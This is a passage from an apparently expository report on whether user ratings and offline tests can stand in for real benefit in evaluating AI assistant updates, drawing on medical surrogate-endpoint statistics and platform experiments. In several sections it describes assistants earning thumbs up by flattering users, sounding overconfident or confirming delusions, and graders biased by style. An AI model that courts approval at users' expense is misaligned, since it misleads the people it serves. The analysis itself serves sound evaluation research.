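The requirement that the treatment affect the outcome is awkward because a company that already knows how an update affects users does not need a surrogate for that update. Buyse and Molenberghs suggest that researchers might relax this requirement. A company would test the conditions on past updates mainly to learn whether it can rely on ratings for similar updates later.

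### More thumbs up, less benefit

Suppose a company trains a new version of its assistant on user ratings and compares it with the old version in an A/B test. Experts also check a random sample of answers from each version to see whether they served the user. The figures are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that get a thumbs up | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those that serve the user | 90% | 75% |
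| Share of the rest that serve the user | 50% | 40% |
| Share of all answers that serve the user | 74% | 68% |

The update raises the surrogate, the share of answers with a thumbs up, by 20 points and lowers the outcome, the share of answers that serve the user, by 6 points. Ratings are informative under both models. With the old model, 90% of thumbs-up answers serve the user, compared with 50% of the rest. With the new model, the figures are 75% and 40%.

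The fourth condition fails because, as in the earlier example of inflated star ratings, a good rating is weaker evidence of a good outcome under the new model. If the condition had held, the new model would have served users 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, a gain of 8 points. A company with no outcome data for the new model would forecast that gain, but the true result is a loss of 6 points. The forecast is 14 points too high because the rate at which answers serve users fell by 15 points among the 80% with a thumbs up and by 10 points among the other 20%.

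An update that made the assistant sound more certain and leave out caveats could have this effect. May and Gillen describe a similar pattern in CARET, a trial in which smokers took beta-carotene to prevent cancer. Within each group, people whose diets contained more beta-carotene survived longer, but the group that took the supplement had more cancers and more deaths.

The success rate among thumbs-up answers can fall without any answer getting worse. Suppose the update changed only the tone, and as a result 20 more of every 100 answers get a thumbs up. If 12 of those 20 serve the user, the success rate among thumbs-up answers falls from 90% (54 of 60) to 82.5% (66 of 80), although every answer is exactly as useful as before. The fourth condition still fails. This is the correct result, because a company relying on the ratings would expect a benefit that does not exist.

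An update can also pass the Prentice criteria by accident. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that, because of confounding, comparing people with the same surrogate value is not equivalent to controlling that value in an experiment. An update might give better answers and also win thumbs up from users with harder problems, whom the assistant helps less often. Among equally rated answers, these two changes could cancel out, and a later update that made only one of them would then fail.

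With star ratings, even the fourth condition is not enough. Buyse and Molenberghs give an invented data set with three surrogate categories that meets it. The treatment moves patients from the middle category into the two outer ones, but 56% of patients have the event in each group. An update could raise the average rating while doing harm. Suppose that one-star answers serve the user 20% of the time, three-star answers 80% and five-star answers 85%, whichever version produced them. If all answers used to get three stars, and now three-quarters get five and the rest get one, the average rises from 3 to 4 stars while the share that serve the user falls from 80% to 69%. The company would need to look at the whole distribution of ratings.

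When the fourth condition fails, a company can add more information to the surrogate. Prentice considered using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for breast cancer death in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without advanced cancer hardly ever died of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Because these requirements conflict, he suggested recording other facts, such as whether any cancer remained after treatment. A thumbs up can likewise mean anything from a perfect answer to a wrong answer the user liked. The company could also record whether the user's program ran, or whether the user asked the same question again the next day, and then repeat the test.

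Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that met his criteria. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which large improvements in blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking did not produce the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Few measures are likely to meet the criteria exactly, so researchers need to know how far a surrogate falls short.

### Failing to find a difference

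Researchers usually check the fourth condition by estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome with and without adjustment for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, treats the condition as met if the effect is no longer statistically significant after adjustment, although it also uses three other methods. But an effect can lose significance because the surrogate accounts for it or because the study is too small to detect what remains.

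Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys sight. The odds of losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year were 1.93 times as high with the drug as with placebo. They asked whether a loss of two lines by six months could serve as a surrogate for this outcome. After they adjusted for the surrogate, the odds ratio was 1.44 and no longer significant (p = 0.34), so the surrogate would pass by the usual rule. Yet an odds ratio of 1.44 would still mean considerable harm, and the data were also compatible with the surrogate explaining none of the drug's effect.

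Under this rule, a company that wants its ratings to pass has a reason to run a small study. In the thumbs-up example, experts who checked only 30 thumbs-up answers from each version would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 75%. If they missed it, the company could report no significant difference.

A better test assumes the ratings are a poor surrogate until the data show otherwise. The company sets in advance the largest difference in success rates it would accept between equally rated answers from the two versions, and the ratings pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. If thumbs-up answers from both versions succeeded 90% of the time, the company would have to check about 4,700 of them from each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. It would also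 have to run the same test on answers without a thumbs up.

### The proportion of the effect explained

In *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) proposed estimating how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β′ is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − β′/β. It equals 1 if no effect remains and 0 if the adjustment makes no difference. To accept a surrogate, they wanted the proportion's lower confidence limit to exceed a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

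They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths from heart disease was −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol levels one year into the trial shrank it to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The case for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate has since become much stronger, so it would have been a mistake to judge cholesterol as a surrogate by the estimate of one half.

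The estimate may have been too low partly because cholesterol levels fluctuate. Adjusting for a single reading removes only part of a drug's effect, even if the person's usual level explains all of it. A single thumbs up is probably an even noisier measure of what a user thinks of an assistant.

Freedman and colleagues calculated that a reasonably precise estimate of how much of an effect a surrogate explains requires an effect on the outcome at least four times its standard error. Even then, a study of a perfect surrogate would have at best a 92% chance of showing that it explained at least half of the effect, and a 25% chance of showing that it explained three-quarters. Drug trials seldom find effects that clear, but an AI company might if it can record both the rating and the outcome for the same answers in an A/B test. To reach that threshold, it would need to check about 1,800 answers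 from each version for the 6-point loss in the thumbs-up example, and about 62,000 for a 1-point loss.

A more basic fault is that the "proportion explained" can be negative or exceed 1, so it is not really a proportion. For the macular degeneration trial, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated it at 0.45, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. In the thumbs-up example, the change in ratings accounts for a gain of 8 percentage points and the total effect is a loss of 6, so the ratings explain −133% of the effect. The result also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the surrogate explains 50% of the effect on the log-odds scale and 73% on the excess-odds scale.

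Buyse and Molenberghs showed that the figure can differ from 1 even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated within each treatment group. The figure combines how closely the two measures agree from person to person with the relative size of the treatment's effects on them. Buyse and Molenberghs recommended estimating these separately, which led to methods that compare effects across many trials.

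### Principal surrogacy

Adjusting for ratings compares groups that the update helped form, because the new model earns a thumbs up on a different set of questions than the old model did. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification to avoid this problem. They grouped people by the pair of surrogate values each person would have without the treatment, S(0), and with it, S(1). The treatment cannot change a person's group, so comparing treated and untreated people within a group is fair.

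According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, when a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in groups where it leaves the surrogate unchanged, and some effect in groups where it changes the surrogate. Manyara and colleagues call the requirement that the outcome change only where the surrogate changes "causal necessity". They add that the surrogate must predict the outcome well.

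Researchers can observe only one of S(0) and S(1) for each patient, so even a trial that measures the outcome may fail to show whether causal necessity holds. In the thumbs-up example, suppose that no question loses its thumbs up when the new model answers it. Out of every 100 questions, 60 then get a thumbs up with either model, 20 only with the new one and 20 with neither. Two quite different accounts fit all the figures from the A/B test:

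| Questions that get a thumbs up | Number | Served by old model | Served by new model, account A | Served by new model, account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With either model | 60 | 54 | 54 | 48 |
| Only with the new model | 20 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| With neither model | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All questions | 100 | 74 | 68 | 68 |

Causal necessity holds in account A, where all the harm falls on questions whose rating changed, and fails in account B, where all the harm falls on questions whose rating stayed the same. An ordinary A/B test could not show which account is correct, however many users it included. Causal necessity is also not enough to make ratings trustworthy, because in account A the answers whose ratings improved are the ones that became less useful.

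An AI developer can send the same question to both versions, ask the same user to rate both answers and have experts check them. It would then know both ratings and both outcomes for each question and could fill in the table directly, which medical researchers can rarely do. Seeing one answer may change how a user rates the next, so some users should see the answers in reverse order. The method suits outcomes that experts can judge from the answer itself, such as accuracy. It doesn't work for a person's debts or exam results six months later, because those can be observed under only one version for each person.

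### Accurate predictions that miss the effect

A company could also train an AI model to predict whether an answer served the user, based on the conversation and the user's reaction, and then use the predictions in place of the outcome. Medical researchers are already trying this. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that the FDA has approved an AI tool that scores liver tissue for use in trials. They warn that predicting well is not enough to make a good surrogate, because the predictor must also detect the particular change through which a treatment works.

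Their simulations show how large the difference can be. Two hidden factors determined the outcome, and the treatment changed only one of them. The first predictor used a poor measurement of the factor that the treatment changed and a perfect measurement of the other, while the second predictor used the reverse. Each predictor accounted for 51% of the variation in the outcome among untreated people. But the first underestimated the treatment's effect by 0.53 on average, and the second by only 0.01. The simulation's equations imply a true effect of about 0.66, so the first predictor missed about four-fifths of it.

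For an AI assistant, the two factors might be how hard the user's problem is and how accurate the answer is. A predictor could do well on past users mainly by recognizing hard problems. Its forecast would then barely change after an update that made the answers less accurate, because the users' problems would be just as hard as before. Testing the predictor on more users of the old model would not reveal this weakness.

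Dean and colleagues also tested the idea on real patients. They trained a model to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and left out patients who had taken anthracyclines or trastuzumab, cancer drugs known to increase the risk. Given one patient who developed heart failure and one who did not, the model would assign the higher risk to the right patient about 85% of the time. Without correction, its predictions captured the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab. Dean and colleagues suggest that the lasting damage from anthracyclines shows up more clearly on an electrocardiogram than the largely reversible effect of trastuzumab. This explanation is plausible, but only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab, and the effects used for comparison came from observational data.

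In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that randomizing the treatment ensures a fair comparison between the treatment groups but does not remove common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. A predictor may learn those common causes. They propose training a surrogate to match the treatment's effects on the outcome for different kinds of people. But their method assumes a version of Prentice's fourth condition, so it cannot detect a harm that bypasses everything the company measures.

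If a company can observe the true outcome for some users of the new version, it can correct the predictions. In the thumbs-up example, a predictor based on the old model would forecast that 82% of the new model's answers serve the user. If experts checked a random sample and found that only 68% did, the company would subtract 14 points from the forecast. Dean and colleagues tested this kind of correction in their simulation, using true outcomes for 5% of the treated people. It reduced the poor predictor's average error from 0.53 to 0.03. The confidence interval was also 29% narrower than with the observed outcomes alone, about what doubling the number of observed outcomes would achieve.

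*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) presents a version that, in large samples, is always more precise than using the observed outcomes alone, however poor the predictions are. It does not require the predictions to meet Prentice's criteria. But the company still has to wait for the outcome in the users it follows, and those users have to be a random sample. Users who volunteer a rating or answer a follow-up survey may differ from everyone else, and a correction based only on them could fail to remove much of the error.

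## Whether effects on a measure predict effects on the outcome

A company deciding whether to launch an update knows how the update changed ratings and wants to predict how it will change the outcome. The most direct evidence is a record of earlier updates for which someone measured both effects. If the updates that raised ratings most also helped users most, a rise in ratings suggests that the new update will help users too. Statisticians call this relationship between effects trial-level association and look for it by comparing the results of many trials.

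### Plotting one effect against another

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, worked out an early version of the method for HIV drugs. They took 15 trials, which together made 24 comparisons between two treatments. For each comparison they calculated the difference in CD4 count after six months and the hazard ratio for developing AIDS or dying within two years. Here are six of the 24:

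| Treatments compared | Difference in CD4 count | Hazard ratio for AIDS or death |
|---|---|---|
| Zidovudine and didanosine, against zidovudine | +71 | 0.63 |
| Zidovudine, against placebo | +56 | 0.36 |
| Zidovudine and zalcitabine, against zidovudine | +36 | 0.71 |
| Nevirapine added to zidovudine and didanosine | +26 | 1.23 |
| Zalcitabine, against zidovudine (first trial) | +17 | 1.09 |
| Zalcitabine, against zidovudine (second trial) | −9 | 1.31 |

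On a plot, each comparison is one point, with the effect on the surrogate along the bottom and the effect on the outcome up the side. Daniels and Hughes fitted a straight line to the points, using the logarithm of the hazard ratio:

effect on outcome = α + β × effect on surrogate + scatter

If the slope β is zero, the surrogate does not help predict treatment effects on the outcome. The intercept α should be zero, because a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged should also leave the outcome unchanged. The scatter is how far the true effects lie from the line, after allowing for chance in each trial. With no scatter, the true effect on the surrogate predicts the true effect on the outcome exactly.

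The CD4 count did fairly well on this test. Every 10 extra cells was associated with a hazard about 9% lower, the intercept was compatible with zero, and there was little scatter. Daniels and Hughes left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others. All 24 results fell within the 95% prediction intervals, but many of the intervals were wide, which makes this less impressive. The interval for the nevirapine comparison ran from a 55% reduction in the hazard to a 36% increase.

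The good fit is surprising, because analyses of individual trials had suggested that the CD4 count explained at most about 30% of zidovudine's benefit. Daniels and Hughes point out that both findings can be correct. Suppose that, for every drug in a class, 30% of the benefit comes from the drug's effect on the CD4 count. A drug that raises the count twice as much then has twice the benefit, so the count predicts the whole benefit even though it explains only 30% of it. Ratings could likewise reflect only a small part of what an update does for users and still predict the whole effect well, if the rest always changed in proportion.

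### Individual-level and trial-level association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed judging a surrogate by two R² values. An R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The first, individual-level association, measures how closely the surrogate tracks the outcome from patient to patient, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. The second, trial-level association, measures how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome from trial to trial.

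They tried this on four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, to see whether the time until the cancer progressed could stand in for survival. Four trials gave too few points to plot, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 points. The R² was 0.89 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level, and they accepted the surrogate. They also reanalyzed the trial of interferon alpha for macular degeneration, which had been too small for a clear answer under the Prentice criteria. Across 36 centers, sight at six months predicted sight at one year with an R² of 0.48 for individuals and 0.69 for treatment effects, and they judged both too low.

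The figure of 0.94 calls for some caution because a few of the "trials" had only two patients. In a group that small, the treated patient may happen to have a slow-growing tumor, and so both progress late and survive long. Points like this fall along a line even if the drug does nothing. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that separates this kind of chance from real differences in the drugs' effects. The R² was similar, at 0.95, but the standard error was 0.098, compared with 0.017 for the simpler analysis.

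A surrogate can predict the outcome well among individual patients even when treatment effects on the surrogate poorly predict treatment effects on the outcome across trials. This happened with tumor shrinkage in a set of colorectal cancer trials. Manyara and colleagues recommend showing a strong association at both the individual and trial levels. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund give most weight to the trial-level association, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025), a paper on kidney disease.

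Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can even meet all the Prentice criteria in every trial and be useless for predicting treatment effects. His construction works as follows if the surrogate is a rating and the outcome is the benefit to users:

| Update | Effect on average rating | Benefit per rating point | Effect on average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
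| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each A/B test, users who give the same rating benefit equally on average, whichever version they have, so Prentice's fourth condition holds. But every update raises ratings, half of the updates leave users worse off, and the size of the rise doesn't predict which ones. A company that had studied only update A would have concluded that ratings were a perfect surrogate, and would then have launched update B even though it leaves users worse off.

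A measure can also fail the fourth condition and still predict effects on the outcome. Suppose every update changes the average rating and the average benefit by the same amount, but ratings differ between users only because of mood. A single rating is then almost no evidence of whether that user benefited, so the fourth condition fails. The change in the average rating still predicts the change in the average benefit perfectly. Companies may therefore still be able to compare updates reliably when individual ratings are unreliable.

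### The surrogate threshold effect

It is hard to decide from an R² whether to accept a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, grades values above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.5 as good and 0.25 or less as poor. The trial-level R² for macular degeneration was good on that scale, yet Buyse and colleagues had rejected the surrogate. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, suggested a more practical figure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some effect on the outcome.

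To find the threshold, a statistician draws a 95% prediction band around the fitted line and finds where the edge of the band crosses "no effect". A treatment that moves the surrogate further than this probably has at least some benefit. A weaker relationship widens the band and raises the threshold.

Daniels and Hughes had already made a similar calculation for the CD4 count. If researchers knew the true difference in the count, it would have to exceed 20 or 30 cells for them to be reasonably sure of a benefit. Trials measure the difference imprecisely, so a drug would need an estimated gain of 30 or 40 cells, and few of the trials had found one that large. The Concorde trial found a gain of 30 cells from early zidovudine but no lasting benefit.

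In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (2008), Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues used 20 trials to calculate how large an effect on a surrogate must be to predict an effect on survival. Ten of the trials, with 10,255 patients, tested drugs given after surgery for early cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The correlation between effects on this measure and effects on survival was 0.94, and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93. A new drug would therefore need to reduce the hazard of recurrence or death by at least 7%, and the whole confidence interval for its hazard ratio would have to be below 0.93.

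In the other ten trials, in advanced cancer, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on survival was even higher, at 0.99, and the threshold was 0.86. But one trial of 150 patients found an extremely large benefit on both measures. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold to 0.77, so a drug would need to reduce the hazard by 23% instead of 14%. Buyse and colleagues found no fault in the trial and kept it in the analysis. Even a drug that passes the threshold may extend survival very little, because passing it predicts only that the benefit is greater than zero.

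### Why a result holds for one class of treatments

The fitted line applies to a new treatment only if it works like the treatments used to fit the line. Daniels and Hughes thought their results could support preliminary approval of an HIV drug, particularly if it was "similar in nature" to the drugs they had studied, nearly all of which attack the virus in the same way. Interleukin-2, which does not attack the virus, raised the CD4 count by an average of 53 cells in the smaller of its two large trials. The line for the antiviral drugs predicts that such a rise would cut the hazard of AIDS or death by about a third, but the trial's hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.70 to 1.18).

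Buyse and colleagues gave a similar warning about colorectal cancer. Their trials had tested chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, and the newer antibody drugs work quite differently. Statisticians have since developed models that let the relationship between surrogate and outcome differ from one class of treatment to another, such as those in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (2020).

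Combining classes of changes can also create a relationship that exists in none of them. In an example by Schultzberg, one class lowers both the surrogate and the outcome by 3 units on average, and another raises both by 3 units. Within each class, the two effects vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other, so the R² is 0. For the two classes together, the R² is 0.81. If the first class were small edits to an assistant's instructions and the second were replacements of the whole language model, the combined R² would reflect only that new models do better than edits on both measures. It would not help a developer choose between two edits.

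Schultzberg also simulated a company that makes this mistake. The R² was 0.72 in one class of changes, 0.02 in the other and 0.27 for both together. The company used the line fitted to both classes to launch changes from the weaker class, aiming for at most 5% of launches to be harmful or useless, but 10.6% were. A rule fitted to the weaker class alone would have sent every change to an A/B test.

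Reward-model scores and Love Reactions had a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of Meta's assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so some relationship clearly exists. But if the versions fell into two groups, such as those trained on Love Reactions and those not, the difference between the groups could account for most of the correlation. The score might then be poor at predicting how a small change to the assistant would affect Love Reactions.

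### Offline tests of AI products

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asked when a company can launch a change to an AI product without an A/B test. His surrogate is an offline test, in which people or another AI model grade the product's answers to a fixed set of tasks. The outcome is what users do. In his main example, an invented customer-support assistant, the offline test measures how often its replies resolve a problem correctly, and the outcome is how often customers need no further help within seven days.

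Random error makes the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is. Both effects contain such error because an offline test covers a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. In the example, real differences between changes account for 80% of the variation in measured offline effects and 50% of the variation in measured effects on customers. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which would make a good surrogate look poor on the lung cancer scale. The company can correct for this by subtracting the known random error from the variation it observes.

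The correction works well only if the company's records are complete. Many companies run an A/B test only after a change has done well offline. Schultzberg considers records that include only the changes that scored above average offline, again with a true R² of 0.6. The correction then subtracts more variation than the records contain, and the R² comes out as 1. A mediocre offline test would look perfect because the company never ran A/B tests on the changes that scored poorly offline.

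More A/B tests or larger task sets don't correct for graders that favor one version. In another of Schultzberg's calculations, an update raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the AI model that grades them is 3 points less likely to rate a good answer as good when it's in the new version's style. The measured share of good answers therefore falls by 0.25 points.

Schultzberg then turns the surrogate threshold effect into a launch rule. The company launches a change without an A/B test only if the chance that it fails to help customers is 10% or less. Even with a true R² of 0.6, which is good for a surrogate, a change has to improve the offline score by at least 2.94 points to pass, while the average change improves it by 0.5. About 14% of changes pass, the company can drop another 6% because they are probably harmful, and the remaining 80% still need an A/B test. With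 an R² of 0.3, fewer than 3% would pass.

He tried the whole procedure on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. An AI model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. Across 183 experiments, the corrected R² between a headline's effect on this rating and its effect on clicks was 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could launch without an A/B test only if it raised the rating by at least 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline qualified.

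The rating measured clarity, and people often click on a headline because it leaves out the point. A rating of how tempting the headlines were might have predicted clicks better, so this result does not show that offline tests are useless in general. Many readers would also say that a clear headline serves them better than one they can't resist, so the surrogate (clarity) may have been closer to their interests than the outcome (clicks) was.

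A good result on Schultzberg's test would therefore not be enough to support a claim about alignment. It would show that an offline test predicts behavior such as clicks or repeat contacts, but someone would still have to show that the behavior predicts whether the product serves people's interests. Even if both relationships are strong, the offline test might be a poor predictor of whether the product serves those interests. If both relationships are positive and each has an R² of 0.6, the R² between the offline test and the final outcome can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

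### Short and long experiments on online platforms

The best evidence for user metrics comes from companies that have kept some experiments running for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed whether a test of a few days or weeks can predict the long-run effect of a permanent change. The paper's standard example is a new ranking algorithm for a feed or search engine, but it notes that changing a chatbot's language model or instructions may raise a similar problem.

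Most participants did not think effects commonly changed sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories, as they do in medicine. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

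The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest tested badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. Effects on retention are especially slow to appear. On social media, a change in ranking takes around a month to produce half of its long-run effect on daily use. If such effects approach their limit exponentially, a two-week test measures only about 30% of the long-run effect.

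Despite this, the participants found it hard to improve on what they call an autosurrogate, the short-run value of the same metric they care about in the long run. A company that cares about daily use in six months would look at daily use this week. Similarly, in medicine, a surrogate close to the outcome tends to be safer. An autosurrogate is less useful to a company, though, if users are slow to change their habits.

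The participants also named three kinds of change where reversals are more likely: those that affect the quality of content, aggressive attempts to earn money from players of online games, and some tests of prices. The experiments on quality are the most relevant to AI assistants:

| Change, tested on a random group of users | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some ranking rules that favor quality, including one against clickbait | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, users were less active overall |
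| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into rewording their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

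A company that relied on the early results for the first three would have kept the clickbait, the trashy videos and the needless notifications. An earlier software bug at Bing also produced misleading gains. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that the bug gave users very poor results, but that searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and some clicked on ads instead.

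### What the agreement at Netflix shows

The 95% figure is strong evidence that Netflix would rarely lose much by deciding early. It is weaker evidence that short-run metrics predict long-run effects, because the first two weeks of a test are also part of the first two months. If the long-run metric is an average over the whole test, about a quarter of its data come from those two weeks, so some of the agreement is automatic.

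Agreement on decisions can also be high when the metric has little predictive value. If only one in ten changes is good enough to launch based on its two-month results, a company that ignored its data and launched nothing would be right 90% of the time. To judge the figure, one would need to know how many of the 200 changes passed at each point, and how well the two-week result identified those that passed at two months.

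There is also little evidence about effects that take longer than two months to appear. Typical experiments last from three days to three months, and Facebook's reversal took up to two years to appear. Sigerson and colleagues write that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve them for their most important changes. They also usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that is obviously bad. As a result, there are few long-term results for changes that look terrible in the first week, some of which might have turned out well.

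An AI company can best judge an update by comparing it with changes of the same kind. An update that makes an assistant respond faster is like most changes that platforms test, so its early effect probably has the same sign as its long-term effect. An update that makes the assistant more flattering is more like clickbait, because users may enjoy it at first and lose trust in it later. Reversals are rare overall, but that offers little reassurance about a flattering update.

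### Predicting the long run from several measures

When no single short-run metric is good enough, a company can combine several of them. Susan Athey and other economists proposed the best-known method, the surrogate index. The company first uses data on past users to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run measures and from characteristics such as age or earlier use. It then uses this model to predict the outcome for every user in a new A/B test. The estimated long-run effect is the average predicted outcome among users with the new version minus the average among users with the old one.

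Margueritte and colleagues list three assumptions behind this method: nothing outside the data influences both the short-run measures and the outcome; the update affects the outcome only through those measures, which is Prentice's fourth condition; and the relationship in the old data still holds for the users in the new test. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent update breaks the second assumption almost by definition, because it keeps acting on users after the short test has ended.

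Many of the workshop's participants also doubted the first assumption. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and are still using it next year, but persuading a busy person to use it more this week may have no lasting effect. Researchers compared the true long-run effect in a 21-month Pandora advertising experiment with estimates from various statistical methods that didn't use the randomization. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. A surrogate index can also look more certain than it is, because its confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the assumptions.

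Two organizations had nevertheless found that effects on such an index correlated highly with long-run effects in their own A/B tests. A biased forecast can still rank good changes above bad ones. The participants also wanted to know why an index had moved before they trusted it, and they generally preferred a simple measure they could explain over a complicated one.

They agreed that it is better to learn the relationship from past experiments, but chance differences between groups can make it look stronger than it is. One group in an A/B test may happen to contain more enthusiasts, who give better ratings and also stay longer. The test then seems to show an effect on both metrics, and many such tests together seem to show that one effect predicts the other. When researchers shuffle users between the groups at random, which removes any real effect, a strong relationship between the two metrics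 often remains. In Schultzberg's simulations, shared errors of this kind made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.98 and raised the share of launches that did not help users from 5% to 12%.

One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves and measure the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they can no longer create a relationship between the two effects. The result still applies only to the kinds of changes tested. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and so starts sending everyone a notification on day seven. More people would return that day, but there would be no reason to expect more of them on day 60.

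### From retention to people's interests

The long-run outcomes in these experiments are mostly commercial, such as daily use, viewing time, subscriptions and revenue. Sigerson and colleagues describe their subject as predicting long-term business outcomes. A platform that finds that this week's retention predicts retention in six months has learned that use predicts later use. A person who asks an assistant about imagined illnesses every night raises both measures, whether or not the answers help them.

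Long-run retention still gives some information about whether a service is in people's interests. Facebook's users eventually became less active without the rules against clickbait, and Bing's users came back less often when the results were poor. People tend to leave a service that wastes their time, if they notice and have an alternative. But retention, like ratings, doesn't reflect harm that people don't trace to the assistant.

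AI companies could study trial-level association directly, with far more trials than medical researchers have. The colorectal cancer studies each had ten trials, while platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If a company measured both users' ratings and the accuracy of their beliefs in 20 tests of similar updates, and found an R² of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.82. With 100 updates it would run from about 0.47 to 0.71, or somewhat wider after allowing for random error in each test. The company would have to include some updates that users disliked and run them long enough to measure their effects.

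## Studies that measured both approval of AI and its effects on people

The public evidence on AI assistants falls far short of the 20 or 100 paired tests needed for a good estimate of trial-level association. It consists of one large study of ratings that people left while using an assistant, and a handful of randomized experiments that each compared a few versions of an AI. Several of the experimenters suspected beforehand that people would like the version that was worse for them, so the changes they tested are not typical of the changes developers make.

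### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model graded each interaction for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, an assistant could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion, or their actions by writing every message to their partner. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one step of human grades on a four-step scale, though that is a loose standard of agreement.

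Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance about sending a message that Claude had drafted.

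This fits the idea that a rating reflects harm only once the user has noticed it. But the contrast partly results from how the researchers sorted the conversations. Regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action, and users who have just told Claude they regret taking its advice are unlikely to leave a thumbs up. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The result for value judgments may also rest on very few conversations, since a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations contained no detectable case.

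Users choose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that they are more likely to do so when a conversation seems very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also did not assign users to conversations at random, so people who seek validation may just give higher ratings. They could largely rule out one other explanation. Coding is Claude's most common use and rarely involves distortion, so frequent coding failures could have lowered the average rating and made personal conversations look good by comparison, but the pattern was similar within each subject area.

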